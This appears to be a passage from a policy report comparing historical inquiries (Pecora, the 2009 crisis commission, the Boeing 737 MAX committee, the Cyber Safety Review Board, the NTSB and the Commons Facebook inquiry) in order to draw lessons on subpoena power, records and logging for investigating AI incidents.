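The match is closest for the two securities laws. The Securities Act of 1933 made sellers of new securities disclose the facts an investor would need. For example, a foreign government selling bonds in the United States had to disclose any default on its foreign debts in the previous twenty years, information that would have been useful to the buyers of Peru's bonds.

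In the autumn of 1933 Pecora showed that Albert Wiggin, the head of Chase National Bank, had made about $4 million around the time of the crash by selling his own bank's shares short, betting that their price would fall. The Securities Exchange Act of 1934 banned company officers from shorting their own companies' shares.

Less dramatic evidence mattered too. The Senate Committee on Banking and Currency had more than a hundred researchers, according to the U.S. Capitol Visitor Center. Its final report, *Stock Exchange Practices* (1934), describes questionnaires sent to 34 exchanges and their members. The answers showed that about 600,000 of the 1.5 million customers of brokers on 29 exchanges in 1929 had been buying on margin, meaning with borrowed money. The 1934 Act let the Federal Reserve limit such borrowing. James Landis, one of the main drafters of these laws, said they had "built completely"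 on Pecora's work, according to Kuttner.

The case is weaker for the Glass-Steagall Act, which separated ordinary banking from the securities business and created federal deposit insurance. Eichengreen (2013), in *Why no Glass-Steagall II?*, points out that Pecora had examined only one commercial bank, National City, before the Act passed, and that the Chase hearings came four months later. Senator Carter Glass had introduced a banking bill in January 1932, and members of Congress had proposed deposit insurance more than a hundred times in fifty years. National City and Chase had already announced that they were closing their securities companies.

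Glass disliked the hearings. He quarrelled with Pecora over the questions to Morgan and complained, "All that is lacking is peanuts and pink lemonade", according to Time's *Now It Is Told*. The Senate passed his bill while Morgan was still testifying.

Some economic historians think Pecora's evidence was misleading. In VoxEU's *Is the New Deal in banking a guide for today?*, Eugene White argues that Pecora picked out the worst cases. White and other researchers found that securities sold by banks' sister companies defaulted less often than those sold by independent investment banks, and that banks with such companies were less likely to fail. Arthur Wilmarth, a law professor, disagrees, arguing in *Prelude to Glass-Steagall* that conflicts of interest pervaded both National City and Chase, and that exposing them helped build support for all three Acts.

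Both could be right about the facts. A bank whose bonds did well on average may still have deceived the people who bought the Peruvian ones. Such deception is a good argument for making sellers disclose what they know, but a much weaker one for breaking up the banks.

The hearings therefore probably deserve a good deal of credit for the securities laws and very little for deposit insurance. *The Rise and Fall of Glass-Steagall* gives them part of the credit for the separation of commercial and investment banking. Joel Seligman, a historian of the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), thought that effective securities legislation might not have passed without the public anger that Pecora aroused. But with thousands of banks failing and a new president in office, Congress would have passed some kind of banking law in 1933 anyway.

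By the committee's own count, the testimony had directly led the tax authorities to demand more than $2 million in unpaid tax and penalties by June 1934, eight times what the investigation had cost.

### A commission with ten members and 22 topics

Congress created the Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission in May 2009 through *111th Congress Public Law 21*. Party leaders appointed its members, who could not be serving officials, and the chair and vice chair had to come from different parties. Phil Angelides, a Democrat and former treasurer of California, became chair, and Bill Thomas, a former Republican congressman, became vice chair. The law set no fixed budget and gave the commission until December 15, 2010 to explain the crisis. It required the commission to examine 22 topics, including monetary policy, executive pay, accounting rules and fraud, as well as the causes of each major financial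 failure.

The commission could issue a subpoena if Angelides and Thomas agreed, or if a majority including at least one Republican appointee voted for it. The four Republicans could therefore block any subpoena if they all opposed it. But because every subpoena needed support from both parties, a bank could hardly dismiss one as a political stunt.

By June 2010 the Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission had issued only 12 subpoenas (Barr 2010, *Goldman joins FCIC's dirty dozen*). Some were "friendly", meaning that the recipient was willing to cooperate (Barr 2010, *Shaming Goldman*). The commission's *Work of the Commission* states that the vast majority of companies and people cooperated voluntarily, though they knew the commission could compel them.

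In 2008 Congress set up the Congressional Oversight Panel to watch over the bank bailout. The panel had a harder time because it had no authority to issue subpoenas or put witnesses under oath. Its deputy chair, Damon Silvers, told Kuttner that the Treasury and Citigroup both insisted the bank was solvent. Silvers was sure they were lying but could not prove it. This is one side's account of a disputed question, which a subpoena for Citigroup's internal valuations might have helped to settle.

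### Goldman Sachs and the five terabytes

In January 2010 the Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission began asking Goldman Sachs for records about its mortgage securities and the customers who traded them. Goldman first delivered records two months after a February deadline, and the commission found them "incomplete and inaccurate", according to A-Team Insight's *US FCIC Criticises State of Goldman's Slow Production of Incomplete and Inaccurate Data*. The commission contacted the bank 15 times in four months.

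Goldman then handed over five terabytes of files, with no index. Angelides said this equaled 2.5 billion pages and accused the bank of trying to run out the clock, according to CNNMoney's *Goldman Sachs subpoenaed by crisis panel* (2010). Thomas compared the delivery to a haystack and said the bank should have handed over the needle, according to Newsday's *Goldman floods crisis commission with documents*. Goldman maintained it had been cooperating.

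The page count is probably much too high because it assumes 2,000 characters to a page. That is about right for plain text, but spreadsheets, scanned papers and email attachments take up far more data per page. Even a small fraction of that total would have been too much for the staff to search by December. Truthout's *Vowing Not to Be Chumps, Financial Inquiry Subpoenas Goldman's Records* reports that at least six other investment banks had supplied the specific information the commission requested.

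The commission announced a subpoena on June 7. It demanded the names of customers whom Goldman had identified only by number, and interviews with ten current and former executives. It also asked for a log of the documents Goldman had given the Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations, which would have helped the staff see what other investigators had requested. Once served, Goldman said it was ready to schedule the interviews, and it testified at public hearings on June 30 and July 1. The subpoena worked quickly, but the dispute had taken about five of the commission's seventeen months.

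The Senate subcommittee that later pursued Backpage had the opposite problem with Goldman. Bean (2016), who directed the subcommittee's staff, recalls in *Investigating the Financial Crisis* that the bank was sending a trickle of documents when everyone else had begun to cooperate. The subcommittee's chairman, Carl Levin, told the staff to question Goldman's chief executive, Lloyd Blankfein, under oath, although they had almost no documents to ask him about. Afterwards the staff told Goldman's lawyers that unless the records arrived, they would question the bank's president next and then the other executives. A few days later the documents began pouring in.

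Bean's first rule for investigators is never to request anything they are not willing to read. The subcommittee's staff met each company beforehand to learn what records it kept and what it called them, and often agreed to take a small, useful batch first. The subcommittee still ended up with more than 50 million pages, but its staff had a much better idea of what to look for.

AI transcripts could cause the same problem. A single transcript of two million tokens would fill roughly 3,000 pages. Software can now search such collections far better than it could in 2010, though OpenAI's outside reviewers found that it still made mistakes. An investigator should first ask for a list of test runs, with dates, models and any alerts, and then choose which transcripts to request. Minnesota's lawyers did something similar when they fought to obtain the tobacco companies' indexes.

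### Why the Dodd-Frank Act came first

The Obama administration published its plan for financial reform in June 2009, a month before party leaders appointed the commissioners. The House passed a bill that December. The commission held its first public hearing on January 13, 2010, and President Obama signed the Dodd-Frank Act in July.

Democrats had good reason not to wait for the commission's report. They held large majorities in both chambers but expected to lose seats in November 2010, and the report wasn't due until six weeks after the election. They did lose the House, so a bill delayed until the report came out would probably have failed. Congress had created this problem itself by setting the commission's deadline so late.

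Pecora's final report also came out late, ten days after the last of the three laws, and made no concrete recommendations, partly because Congress had already acted. This did little harm because newspapers had been printing the evidence for sixteen months.

The commission also held hearings while Congress was considering Dodd-Frank, but it was often less well prepared than Pecora had been. It questioned Blankfein in public in January 2010, the same month it began asking his bank for the missing records. According to the Levin Center, Pecora scheduled hearings only after his staff had found something important.

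The Senate subcommittee published its report in 2011, but it had already held four hearings in April 2010, with internal emails to show the witnesses. Bean credits the hearings with helping to break a Republican filibuster that was keeping the bill from debate. The timing fits, since senators questioned Goldman's executives on April 27 and Republicans gave way the next day. However, Bean is describing her own work, and the SEC's fraud suit against Goldman, filed eleven days before that hearing, may also have played a part.

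### How the commission split

The six Democratic appointees approved the report and the four Republicans dissented. The majority concluded that the crisis had been avoidable. It blamed weak regulation, reckless management and excessive borrowing, among other things.

Thomas and two colleagues, Keith Hennessey and Douglas Holtz-Eakin, argued that this account was too broad and put too much weight on American deregulation. Several European countries had different rules but suffered similar housing bubbles and bank failures, so the three attributed more of the crisis to the worldwide flow of cheap credit. In a separate dissent, Peter Wallison blamed US housing policy, especially pressure on the mortgage companies Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac to support loans to riskier borrowers. Later studies of mortgage data have not supported his view.

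The majority's report had 6,711 footnotes, while the dissent by Thomas and his colleagues had nine, according to KUNC's *The Crisis Reports* (2011). These dissenters mostly disagreed with the majority about how much weight each cause deserved, and more documents from Goldman would not have settled that. KUNC judged that the reports differed more in style than in substance. That is a fair description of Thomas's dissent, which accepted many of the same facts as the majority, but not of Wallison's.

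The subpoena rule had encouraged the parties to cooperate in gathering evidence, but nothing in the law encouraged them to agree on what the evidence meant. On the Senate subcommittee, the parties did both. The staffs of Levin and the senior Republican, Tom Coburn, reviewed documents and interviewed witnesses together, and the two senators signed a joint report of about 750 pages even though they disagreed about most political questions.

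They also had an easier task. They studied a few companies to answer narrower factual questions, such as why rating agencies had given their safest grade to securities that contained risky mortgages, rather than trying to rank every cause of a worldwide crisis. An AI inquiry could similarly ask why a company continued a particular test after a warning. A commission told to explain "the risks of AI" would be more likely to split according to its members' existing views.

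### What the commission left behind

The commission's searchable archive of documents and many of its interviews is still online. It includes surveys of hedge funds and a history of a single mortgage security, traced through the people who made and sold it. Economists and lawyers who distrust the report can examine the evidence themselves, as Pecora's critics have done with his transcripts and exhibits.

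Clayton Holdings, which checked samples of mortgages for investment banks, told the commission that 28% of the loans it reviewed in 2006 and 2007 had failed to meet the required standards, and that banks had accepted 39% of those loans anyway. The federal agency that oversees Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac drew on Clayton's evidence when it sued large banks in 2011.

Congress had also told the commission to refer to prosecutors anyone who might have broken the law, and it made several referrals without publishing the names. After the National Archives opened some of the files in 2016, Senator Elizabeth Warren counted nine individuals among the referrals and complained that the Justice Department had prosecuted none of them. Prosecutors may have been timid, or the cases may have been weak, since the commission needed to find only that a person might have broken the law. Without an explanation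 from the department, outsiders could not tell why no one was prosecuted.

### How much the design mattered

Eichengreen thinks the severity of the Depression explains the stronger reforms of the 1930s. After 2008, officials prevented the worst, which removed much of the pressure for radical change. He doubts that Pecora made the public much angrier at bankers than it was in 2010.

The severity of the crashes explains what Congress did well, but it explains little about what the inquiries found. The Senate Banking Committee investigated Wall Street for almost a year during the worst of the Depression and learned very little until it used its subpoenas and hired Ferdinand Pecora. After the 2008 crash, the Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations and the Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission studied the same crisis at the same time, but the subcommittee was already questioning witnesses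 about Goldman Sachs's emails while the commission was still asking for basic records.

Who controlled the questioning probably made a difference too. Ten commissioners who take turns with a witness will struggle to follow up an evasive answer, because the next member usually wants to ask about something else. Any congressional committee could let an experienced lawyer do most of the questioning, as the senators did with Pecora, but its members would have to give up their own time in front of the cameras. Kuttner considers the senators' willingness to do so unique in the history of Congress.

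## Boeing's 737 MAX and Microsoft's cloud breach: investigating with and without a subpoena

Two crashes of Boeing's 737 MAX airliner, in October 2018 and March 2019, killed 346 people, and a committee of the US House of Representatives investigated how the company designed the plane. In 2023 Chinese hackers read senior US officials' email through Microsoft's cloud service, and a federal review board investigated how they got in. Only the committee could issue subpoenas. Both inquiries examined a company's engineering decisions, so they are closer to an inquiry into an AI incident than the tobacco and banking cases are.

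The committee seems to have got Boeing's records mostly by asking for them, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of subpoena power. A third body, the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), can compel evidence but usually works alongside the companies it investigates.

| | House Transportation Committee | Cyber Safety Review Board | NTSB |
|---|---|---|---|
| Case | Design of the 737 MAX, 2019–2020 | Microsoft email breach, 2023–2024 | 737 MAX door-plug failure, 2024–2025 |
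| Created by | The House | A presidential order | An act of Congress |
| Power to compel | Subpoena, held in reserve | None | Subpoena and inspection |
| Investigators | The majority party's staff | Part-time officials and industry experts, with some staff | Permanent specialists |
| The company's part | Supplied records and witnesses | Gave briefings and written answers | Joined the investigation as a party |

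### How the committee got Boeing's records

Peter DeFazio, an Oregon Democrat, chaired the House committee. Days after the second crash, he threatened to subpoena Boeing and the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which certifies aircraft as safe, according to The Hill's *House Transportation Committee chairman threatens to subpoena Boeing, FAA communication*. On April 1, 2019, he requested records from both. Boeing had not supplied a single document by the time of a hearing in mid-May, and DeFazio said he hoped it would do so voluntarily. Sludge's opinion piece *Trump's FAA Is Captured by Boeing and Only Ted Cruz Is Outraged* (2019) called this meek and asked why he did not issue a subpoena.

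Boeing then began to cooperate. By September it had supplied many documents, and the committee had asked to interview several employees. The committee asked as a courtesy, without using its subpoena power, according to HeraldNet's *House leaders want to talk to employees who worked on 737 MAX*.

*The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020), the House Transportation Committee's final report, summarises the committee's investigation. Staff sent 12 letters requesting records, held five hearings, conducted about two dozen interviews and heard from numerous whistleblowers, but the summary mentions no subpoenas. When the investigation ended in September 2020, the committee had about 600,000 pages of records, including nearly 550,000 from Boeing and more than 42,000 from the FAA.

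Boeing cooperated under heavy pressure. DeFazio could have issued a subpoena at any time, and the Justice Department was running a criminal investigation. Airlines could not fly the MAX until the FAA lifted its grounding order, so Boeing had a strong reason to avoid looking obstructive. An AI company, by contrast, can usually keep selling its models while under investigation.

Even so, Boeing was slow to hand over its most damaging messages. On October 18, 2019, the committee received a 2016 exchange in which Mark Forkner, the 737's chief technical pilot, told a colleague that he had "basically lied to the regulators (unknowingly)". In the House Transportation Committee's *Chair DeFazio Blasts Boeing about Newly-Revealed Messages* (2019), DeFazio complained that Boeing had apparently held the messages for several months. News reports said that Boeing had given them to the Justice Department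 in February, which would mean prosecutors had them about eight months before Congress did.

On December 23 Boeing gave congressional investigators about 150 more pages. It published them on January 9, 2020, after intense pressure from Congress, according to Aviation Week's *House Lawmakers Assail Boeing Following Latest Email Dump*. In one message a company pilot called the aircraft "designed by clowns" (Johnsson and Beene, 2020, *‘Designed by clowns…supervised by monkeys:’ Internal Boeing messages slam 737 Max*). The dull minutes and test records in the rest of the collection are much more informative to an investigator than that famous line.

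### What the records showed about MCAS

The Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System, or MCAS, was flight-control software that automatically pushed the aircraft's nose down in certain conditions. Boeing added it because the MAX's larger engines and their position on the wing affected the plane's stability. MCAS relied on only one of the two sensors that measure the angle between the aircraft and the oncoming air. In both crashes, that sensor gave false readings, MCAS repeatedly pushed the nose down, and the pilots could not recover.

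Accident investigators in Indonesia and Ethiopia worked out much of this from the wreckage and flight recorders. The committee added a history of what Boeing's staff had known and decided:

- **November 2012.** A Boeing test pilot took more than ten seconds to respond when MCAS activated unexpectedly in a simulator, and called the result "catastrophic". Federal guidance assumes that pilots will respond within four seconds.
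- **June 2013.** Minutes of a meeting warned that if Boeing presented MCAS as a new function, "there may be a greater certification and training impact". Staff planned to describe it as an addition to an existing system.
- **December 2015.** An engineer asked whether MCAS was vulnerable to the failure of a single sensor.
- **March 2016.** Managers approved a redesign that gave MCAS more power at low speeds. Hours later, Boeing asked the FAA for permission to remove MCAS from the pilots' manual. The officials who agreed did not know about the redesign.
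- **June 2016.** After a test flight, another engineer asked whether repeated activation was a safety issue. A colleague thought it was not, but noted that a pilot could end up fighting the system.

The committee also found a financial motive. Boeing had promised Southwest Airlines a discount of at least $1 million per aircraft if the FAA required pilots to train for the MAX in a simulator. Southwest had ordered 200 and held an option on 191 more, so the requirement could have cost Boeing nearly $400 million on this one contract.

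Not all of these records point to deliberate concealment. The committee could not tell whether managers had coordinated the redesign with the request to change the manual. Michael Teal, the chief project engineer, said he had approved the redesign without knowing that MCAS relied on one sensor, which suggests poor management more than concealment. A jury acquitted Forkner of fraud in 2022.

The 2012 test is harder for Boeing to explain. The company told DeFazio that it had relied on standard industry assumptions about how quickly pilots react, and that these had proved wrong. Boeing's engineers thought the test result important enough to repeat in six internal documents between 2015 and 2018, although a single simulator session is weak evidence. Boeing confirmed that it had no record of giving any of them to the FAA, and said it had not been required to. The House Transportation Committee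 agreed that no rule had required it.

### What the regulator had delegated to Boeing

The FAA does not have enough engineers to check every part of a new airliner, so it lets manufacturers' employees do some of the work. Under a programme called Organization Designation Authorization, certain Boeing staff, still paid by Boeing, acted as the agency's "authorized representatives" and checked whether designs met its rules.

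The committee documented four instances in which these representatives failed to represent the FAA's interests. One agreed to the 2013 plan to play down MCAS. Another raised concerns in 2016 about repeated activation and faulty sensor readings, the two problems that later brought the planes down. Boeing colleagues discounted the concerns, and the representative did not report them to the FAA. At least four representatives knew about the ten-second test and did not report it.

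A whistleblower gave the committee a 2016 Boeing survey of its representatives. Of those who responded, 39% said they had experienced "undue pressure" and 29% worried about the consequences of reporting it. Boeing is unlikely to have published the survey, and the committee might not have known to ask for it.

The FAA was slower than Boeing to produce records. By October 2019 it had identified more than 500,000 relevant emails but delivered only a few hundred, according to the House Transportation Committee's *In New Letter to Transportation Secretary Chao, Chair DeFazio Sharply Questions Why* (2019). In one of those emails, Forkner joked to an FAA official about "jedi-mind tricking regulators" into accepting the training he wanted. A year later the Transportation Department, the FAA's parent agency, still had not told the committee which searches it had run.

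The FAA's records also reflected badly on the agency. After the first crash, the agency estimated that without a fix to MCAS, the MAX fleet could suffer 15 more fatal crashes over its lifetime, killing over 2,900 people. It let the aircraft keep flying while Boeing worked on the software, and the second crash came three months later. An inquiry that had asked only Boeing for records would have missed this decision.

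### From the findings to the 2020 law

Congress passed the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act in December 2020, three months after the committee published its report. Several provisions closely match the committee's findings.

| Finding | Provision of the 2020 law |
|---|---|
| Boeing did not tell the FAA about the ten-second test | Manufacturers must disclose safety-critical information, including how systems that act without a pilot's command can fail |
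| Boeing staff acting for the FAA felt pressure from the company | The FAA must approve their appointment, and managers may not interfere with their work |
| The FAA delegated work on a system it did not fully understand | The FAA must check assumptions about pilots' behaviour before it delegates the review of certain new critical features |
| The FAA excused the MAX from a modern system of cockpit alerts | New airliners certified after December 2022 must have one |

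The committee did the most to bring about the disclosure rule. It obtained the evidence of the ten-second test and made it public at a hearing in October 2019. The final report said that Boeing's silence about the test "argues strongly for a disclosure requirement", and Congress then wrote one.

Other inquiries had already criticised the FAA's delegation of work and its assumptions about pilots. An international panel of regulators and the NTSB both reported in the autumn of 2019, and a special committee advising the Transportation Department followed in January 2020. In the House Transportation Committee's *Chairs DeFazio, Larsen Release Statements on Newly-Released Report on Certification Process* (2020), DeFazio promised to consider the special committee's recommendations. Congress would probably have tightened certification after 346 deaths even if DeFazio had never seen an internal email,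 though perhaps with a weaker rule on disclosure.

Boeing had not finished certifying two further versions of the MAX when the law's cockpit-alert deadline arrived. In December 2022, Congress exempted them in return for other safety improvements.

### The door plug

On January 5, 2024, a panel covering an unused exit blew out of an Alaska Airlines 737 MAX 9 a few minutes after take-off. Nobody died. The NTSB found that the panel, called a door plug, had been missing the four bolts that should have held it in place. Workers at Boeing's factory in Renton, Washington, had opened the plug for a repair, closed it without refitting the bolts, and made no record of the job.

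The 2020 law was mainly about how the FAA certifies designs, so it had little bearing on a mistake in a factory. But the committee had heard a lot about the Renton factory. Ed Pierson, a senior manager there, wrote to the head of the 737 programme in June 2018 that "all my internal warning bells are going off". Pierson testified that when he suggested pausing production, as the military would, he was told that the military is not a profit-making organisation. The final report had a chapter on production pressure, but Congress did much less about it than about certification.

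In May 2021 DeFazio and Rick Larsen, who chaired the aviation subcommittee, asked for new records on continuing production faults, as the House Transportation Committee's *Chairs DeFazio and Larsen Seek New Records from Boeing and FAA* (2021) announced. Boeing had cut hundreds of quality-inspector jobs since 2019, according to Arkansas Online's *Boeing's quality lapses scrutinized*. DeFazio retired at the start of 2023, and Larsen lost his chairmanship when Republicans took control of the House.

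The law's main measure for factories required the FAA to make manufacturers adopt a formal system for finding and managing safety risks. The agency did not issue the final rule until April 2024, and it gave manufacturers three years to comply. Boeing already ran such a system voluntarily when the plug blew out, so an earlier deadline might not have helped. An expert panel created by the law reported in February 2024 that Boeing's senior managers and its other staff had very different views of the company's safety culture.

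The investigation therefore helped fix the problem it had documented best, a manufacturer not telling its regulator about a test result that revealed a danger, but it did not change how Boeing built aircraft.

### Microsoft and the stolen key

In 2021 President Biden ordered the creation of the Cyber Safety Review Board to study major hacking incidents. The board belonged to the Department of Homeland Security, and its members were government officials and private security experts who kept their other jobs. It had no subpoena power. In 2023 the department asked Congress to grant the board that power, but Congress did not act.

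The Cyber Safety Review Board investigated the Microsoft breach as its third case and published its findings in *Review of the Summer 2023 Microsoft Exchange Online Intrusion* (2024). A group linked to the Chinese government had obtained a secret signing key that Microsoft used to issue the digital passes that let users into their accounts. The key dated from 2016 and should have worked only for consumer accounts, but a flaw in Microsoft's software let it open business and government ones too. The hackers broke into the mailboxes of 22 organisations and more than 500 people, including the commerce secretary and the US ambassador to China. They downloaded about 60,000 emails from the State Department alone.

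The board concluded that the intrusion "should never have occurred" and that Microsoft's security culture was inadequate. Microsoft had stopped replacing old consumer keys in 2021, after replacing them manually caused a major outage, and had no system to warn staff that a key was out of date. Other large cloud companies had protections that Microsoft lacked. The State Department discovered the intrusion using detailed logs that Microsoft supplied only to customers who paid extra.

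The board reached these severe findings even though it had no power to compel evidence. Microsoft gave it extensive briefings and written answers, and the board's leaders thanked the company for its "full cooperation".

### How Microsoft came to correct its account of the cause

On September 6, 2023, Microsoft said in a blog post that a system crash in 2021 had produced a file containing the key, that the file had ended up on the company's main network, and that the hackers had probably taken it through an engineer's account. Soon afterwards, Microsoft realised that it had no evidence of a crash file containing the key.

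Microsoft told the board this in November but did not tell the public. It argued the errors were "not material". The board disagreed, because customers who believed Microsoft had found the cause would underestimate their own risk. The board kept asking Microsoft when it would publish a correction. At one point Microsoft replied that explaining how it was considering the matter would reveal privileged legal advice.

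On March 5, 2024, Microsoft told the board it would update the post soon, and a week later it did. The board's report is dated March 20, and the Department of Homeland Security published it on April 2, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Cyber Safety Review Board Report Slams Microsoft Security Failures*. The timing suggests that Microsoft acted because the report was about to expose the error. OpenAI's outside reviewers had similar leverage when they said they would publish the gap in their transcripts.

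The correction did not settle the main question of how the hackers got the key. Microsoft had investigated 46 theories and confirmed none of them.

### What cooperation depended on

Microsoft had good reasons to help the board. The US government was both a victim of the breach and one of Microsoft's most important customers. Senator Ron Wyden had already called for several federal agencies to investigate, so refusing might have led to something worse than the board's review. The board could also have reported a refusal publicly. A company with few government customers would have had less to lose by refusing.

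Voluntary cooperation also produced a different kind of evidence. The committee's report on Boeing quotes emails, minutes and test records that staff wrote at the time. The board's footnotes on Microsoft's decisions mostly cite meetings with the company and its written answers. The public therefore knows what Boeing's staff wrote when they decided to play down MCAS, but not who at Microsoft decided to stop replacing the keys, what warnings they had received, or who delayed the correction.

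The lack of a subpoena may not be the whole explanation. The board wanted to improve cloud security and may not have cared much about individual managers. But if it had asked for their emails and Microsoft had refused, it could not have forced the company to hand them over.

Many of the other footnotes contain only the word "Anonymized". Anonymity probably encouraged some people to talk, but it prevents readers from checking what they said.

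Several improvements at Microsoft began before the report. In July 2023 the company promised to give more customers detailed logs, and that November it launched a security programme, the Secure Future Initiative. But the report probably strengthened the programme. In May 2024 Microsoft said it would tie part of its senior executives' pay to security, and in June its president, Brad Smith, told a House committee that the company accepted responsibility for every problem the board had identified. Robert Joyce, a former board member, has credited Microsoft with significant effort since (Joyce (2024), in *Cyber Safety Review Board*).

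### Conflicts of interest and the board's dismissal

Several of the board's private members worked for companies that competed with Microsoft or sold security products. Its usual deputy chair, Heather Adkins, a Google executive, recused herself from the Microsoft review. Her replacement, Dmitri Alperovitch, had co-founded CrowdStrike, a Microsoft competitor, but had since left. Witnesses at a Senate hearing in January 2024 discussed whether a board of part-time industry members could be independent, and some favoured full-time members.

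The conflict matters most for the board's finding that other cloud companies had better protections. The board based its description of Google's defences largely on what Google told it. Google may well have been right, but the board did not investigate Google's systems as closely as Microsoft's. The conflict casts less doubt on the main findings, because Microsoft itself confirmed most of the underlying facts and later accepted the report.

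Conflicts of interest can also cause a board to avoid a subject. Biden ordered the board to first review the SolarWinds attack, in which Russian hackers entered federal networks, partly by exploiting a weakness in a Microsoft product. ProPublica, an investigative news organisation, reported in 2024 that the board had never done so. Officials said earlier studies had covered the attack.

On January 20, 2025, the first day of President Trump's second term, the Department of Homeland Security dismissed the members of all its advisory committees, including the board, saying it wanted to stop the misuse of resources. The board's members were investigating Salt Typhoon, a Chinese hacking campaign against US telephone companies, and never finished. No law protected their positions, because a president had created the board by executive order, so the next administration could dismiss them by memo.

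### The National Transportation Safety Board

Congress created the NTSB in 1967 and made it fully independent of the Transportation Department in the 1970s. It has five members, whom the president nominates and the Senate confirms, and no more than three can belong to the same party. Its staff of about 400 includes engineers, pilots and specialists in human behaviour. They investigate accidents all year round, so they do not need to learn the subject after each disaster. Several proposals for an AI incident board take the NTSB as their model.

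An investigation follows a settled procedure:

1. The NTSB sends a team to the accident and takes control of the wreckage and recorders.
2. It invites organisations with useful knowledge to join as parties. These usually include the manufacturer, the airline and the pilots' union, and in aviation accidents the FAA always takes part. The parties supply technical experts but may not send lawyers.
3. The parties help establish the facts and can propose conclusions. They take no part in the NTSB's own analysis, and may not release information about the investigation without permission.
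4. The members vote in public on the probable cause and on recommendations.
5. The staff track each recommendation and publish whether the recipient's response is acceptable. The transportation secretary must reply within 90 days, but a company does not have to reply at all.

The NTSB can't force anyone to adopt its recommendations, though it says recipients have accepted more than 80% of them over its history. That figure counts minor and major recommendations equally.

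The party system gives investigators quick access to people who understand the aircraft, but it depends on the company's goodwill. On March 6, 2024, two months after the door-plug accident, the NTSB's chair, Jennifer Homendy, told a Senate committee that Boeing had still not provided important documents or access to staff, according to AviationPros' *Sen. Cantwell to Boeing* (2024). Boeing soon said it had supplied the full list of workers who handled the doors, so the public complaint seems to have worked faster than a subpoena would have.

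In June 2024 Boeing gave reporters information about the investigation without permission. In response, the NTSB cut off the company's access to further investigative material and said it would subpoena Boeing to appear at a hearing. Boeing lost one of the main benefits of being a party to the investigation, which is seeing the evidence as it comes in.

The NTSB isn't immune to politics either. Trump removed its vice chair, Alvin Brown, in May 2025. But the staff and the law remained. The members met the following month and published their findings on the door plug. They blamed Boeing for failing to train and supervise its factory workers properly, and faulted the FAA's oversight.

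### Records that never existed

Each of these inquiries depended on records that someone had made and kept. Microsoft could not explain how it lost the key, partly because it did not have the logs. The Commerce Department, another victim, could not trace the hackers' earlier activity because it had not bought the premium service and Microsoft had not collected the data. Boeing had no paperwork on the removal of the door plug, so the NTSB reconstructed the job partly from a photograph that workers had texted.

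Aviation investigators have an advantage here because the law requires airliners to carry flight recorders. But the Alaska Airlines plane's voice recorder kept only two hours of sound, and nobody switched it off in time, so it recorded over the blowout. Later in 2024, Congress ordered airlines to move to 25-hour recorders. A rule on what AI companies must log, and for how long, could matter as much to a future investigation as the power to demand the logs.

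### Does leaving out blame make people more candid?

Under its rules, the NTSB does not determine anybody's rights or liabilities when it investigates. The reasoning is that the person who knows most about an accident is often the one who made the mistake. If talking to investigators could get that person fired or the employer sued, investigators will hear less and the next accident will be harder to prevent. For the same reason, federal law bars lawyers from using the NTSB's reports as evidence in lawsuits over an accident.

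Homendy applied this reasoning a week after her testimony, when she wrote to senators that the public focus on the door workers' names could discourage Boeing employees from coming forward, and that the NTSB would protect their identities.

The best evidence for the argument comes from the Aviation Safety Reporting System, a separate programme that NASA has run since 1976. Pilots, air traffic controllers and others now send it about 100,000 confidential reports of errors and near misses a year. The FAA generally agrees not to penalise people who promptly report their own unintentional violations. Without that protection, most of these reports would probably not be sent, although nobody knows the exact number.

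Critics object that this approach helps companies escape liability. The manufacturer takes part in the investigation and learns the evidence early, which helps it prepare for lawsuits, while the victims' families and their lawyers are excluded. Researchers at RAND, a policy institute, warned in 2000 that companies facing lawsuits had a conflict of interest as parties to an investigation.

The restriction on evidence is narrower than this objection suggests. It covers the NTSB's conclusions about the cause, but lawyers can still use the facts its investigators gather. Families can also get a company's records through discovery. In 2021 Boeing accepted liability in court for the Ethiopian crash, and the families suing it gave up their claim to punitive damages.

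Boeing avoided a criminal conviction because of decisions by the Justice Department, which could have made the same decisions if the NTSB did not exist. In January 2021 prosecutors agreed to postpone a fraud case in return for $2.5 billion, most of which was compensation for airlines. After the door plug blew out, they said Boeing had broken the agreement. The company offered to plead guilty, but a judge rejected the terms, and in 2025 the department dropped the case in exchange for further payments and safety spending.

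The argument for leaving out blame is much stronger for individuals than for companies. A mechanic who forgot four bolts may well tell the truth if it will not lead to punishment. A company with billions of dollars at stake will have lawyers check what it says whether or not the investigation assigns blame. The committee's best evidence against Boeing was in messages and test records that staff had written years before anyone investigated, so a promise of leniency to the company would not have made them more candid. An investigator could therefore reasonably protect the employees who talk while compelling the company to hand over its records.

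## Facebook's internal documents in two legislatures

British and American legislators have obtained internal documents from Facebook, which renamed itself Meta in 2021. The records were mostly emails, slide decks and research on users. AI companies keep similar material, so these inquiries are the nearest precedent for legislators investigating a large software developer. A House of Commons committee took its documents from a businessman visiting London. A subcommittee of the US House of Representatives asked the company for them, and the Senate relied on copies from a former employee, Frances Haugen. Juries and state attorneys general later did more with Facebook's records than Congress had.

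### How the Commons committee got the Six4Three emails

In 2018 the Commons Digital, Culture, Media and Sport Committee was investigating disinformation. That March the public learned that Cambridge Analytica, a political consultancy, had acquired data on tens of millions of Facebook users through a quiz app. The committee, chaired by the Conservative MP Damian Collins, invited Facebook's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, to explain. He refused three times, although he testified to the US Congress in April. Facebook sent other executives, and the MPs complained that it had deliberately chosen people who did not know the answers (Nieman Lab, 2019).

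The committee then found another source in Six4Three, a small American app developer that had sued Facebook in California in 2015 after the company cut off developers' access to data about users' friends. Six4Three's lawyers had obtained internal Facebook emails in discovery, and the court had sealed them. When Six4Three's founder, Ted Kramer, came to London on business in November 2018, the committee ordered him to hand over the emails.

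Accounts of what happened next differ. According to Fortune (2018), the serjeant at arms, Parliament's security officer, went to Kramer's hotel. Kramer refused to comply and was escorted to Parliament, where he was threatened with fines and imprisonment. Kennon (2018), in *The DCMS Committee, Facebook and parliamentary powers and privilege*, called it "inconceivable" that any official would have had permission to make such a threat, since the Commons last fined anyone in 1666 and last imprisoned anyone in 1880. Kennon was the Commons' senior committee official until 2016 but did not witness these events. Kramer later told the California court that he had panicked and copied files onto a USB stick.

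The order probably worked because its recipient, a foreign visitor, did not know how little the committee could do to him. Dominic Cummings knew the committee had little power over him and ignored it the same year.

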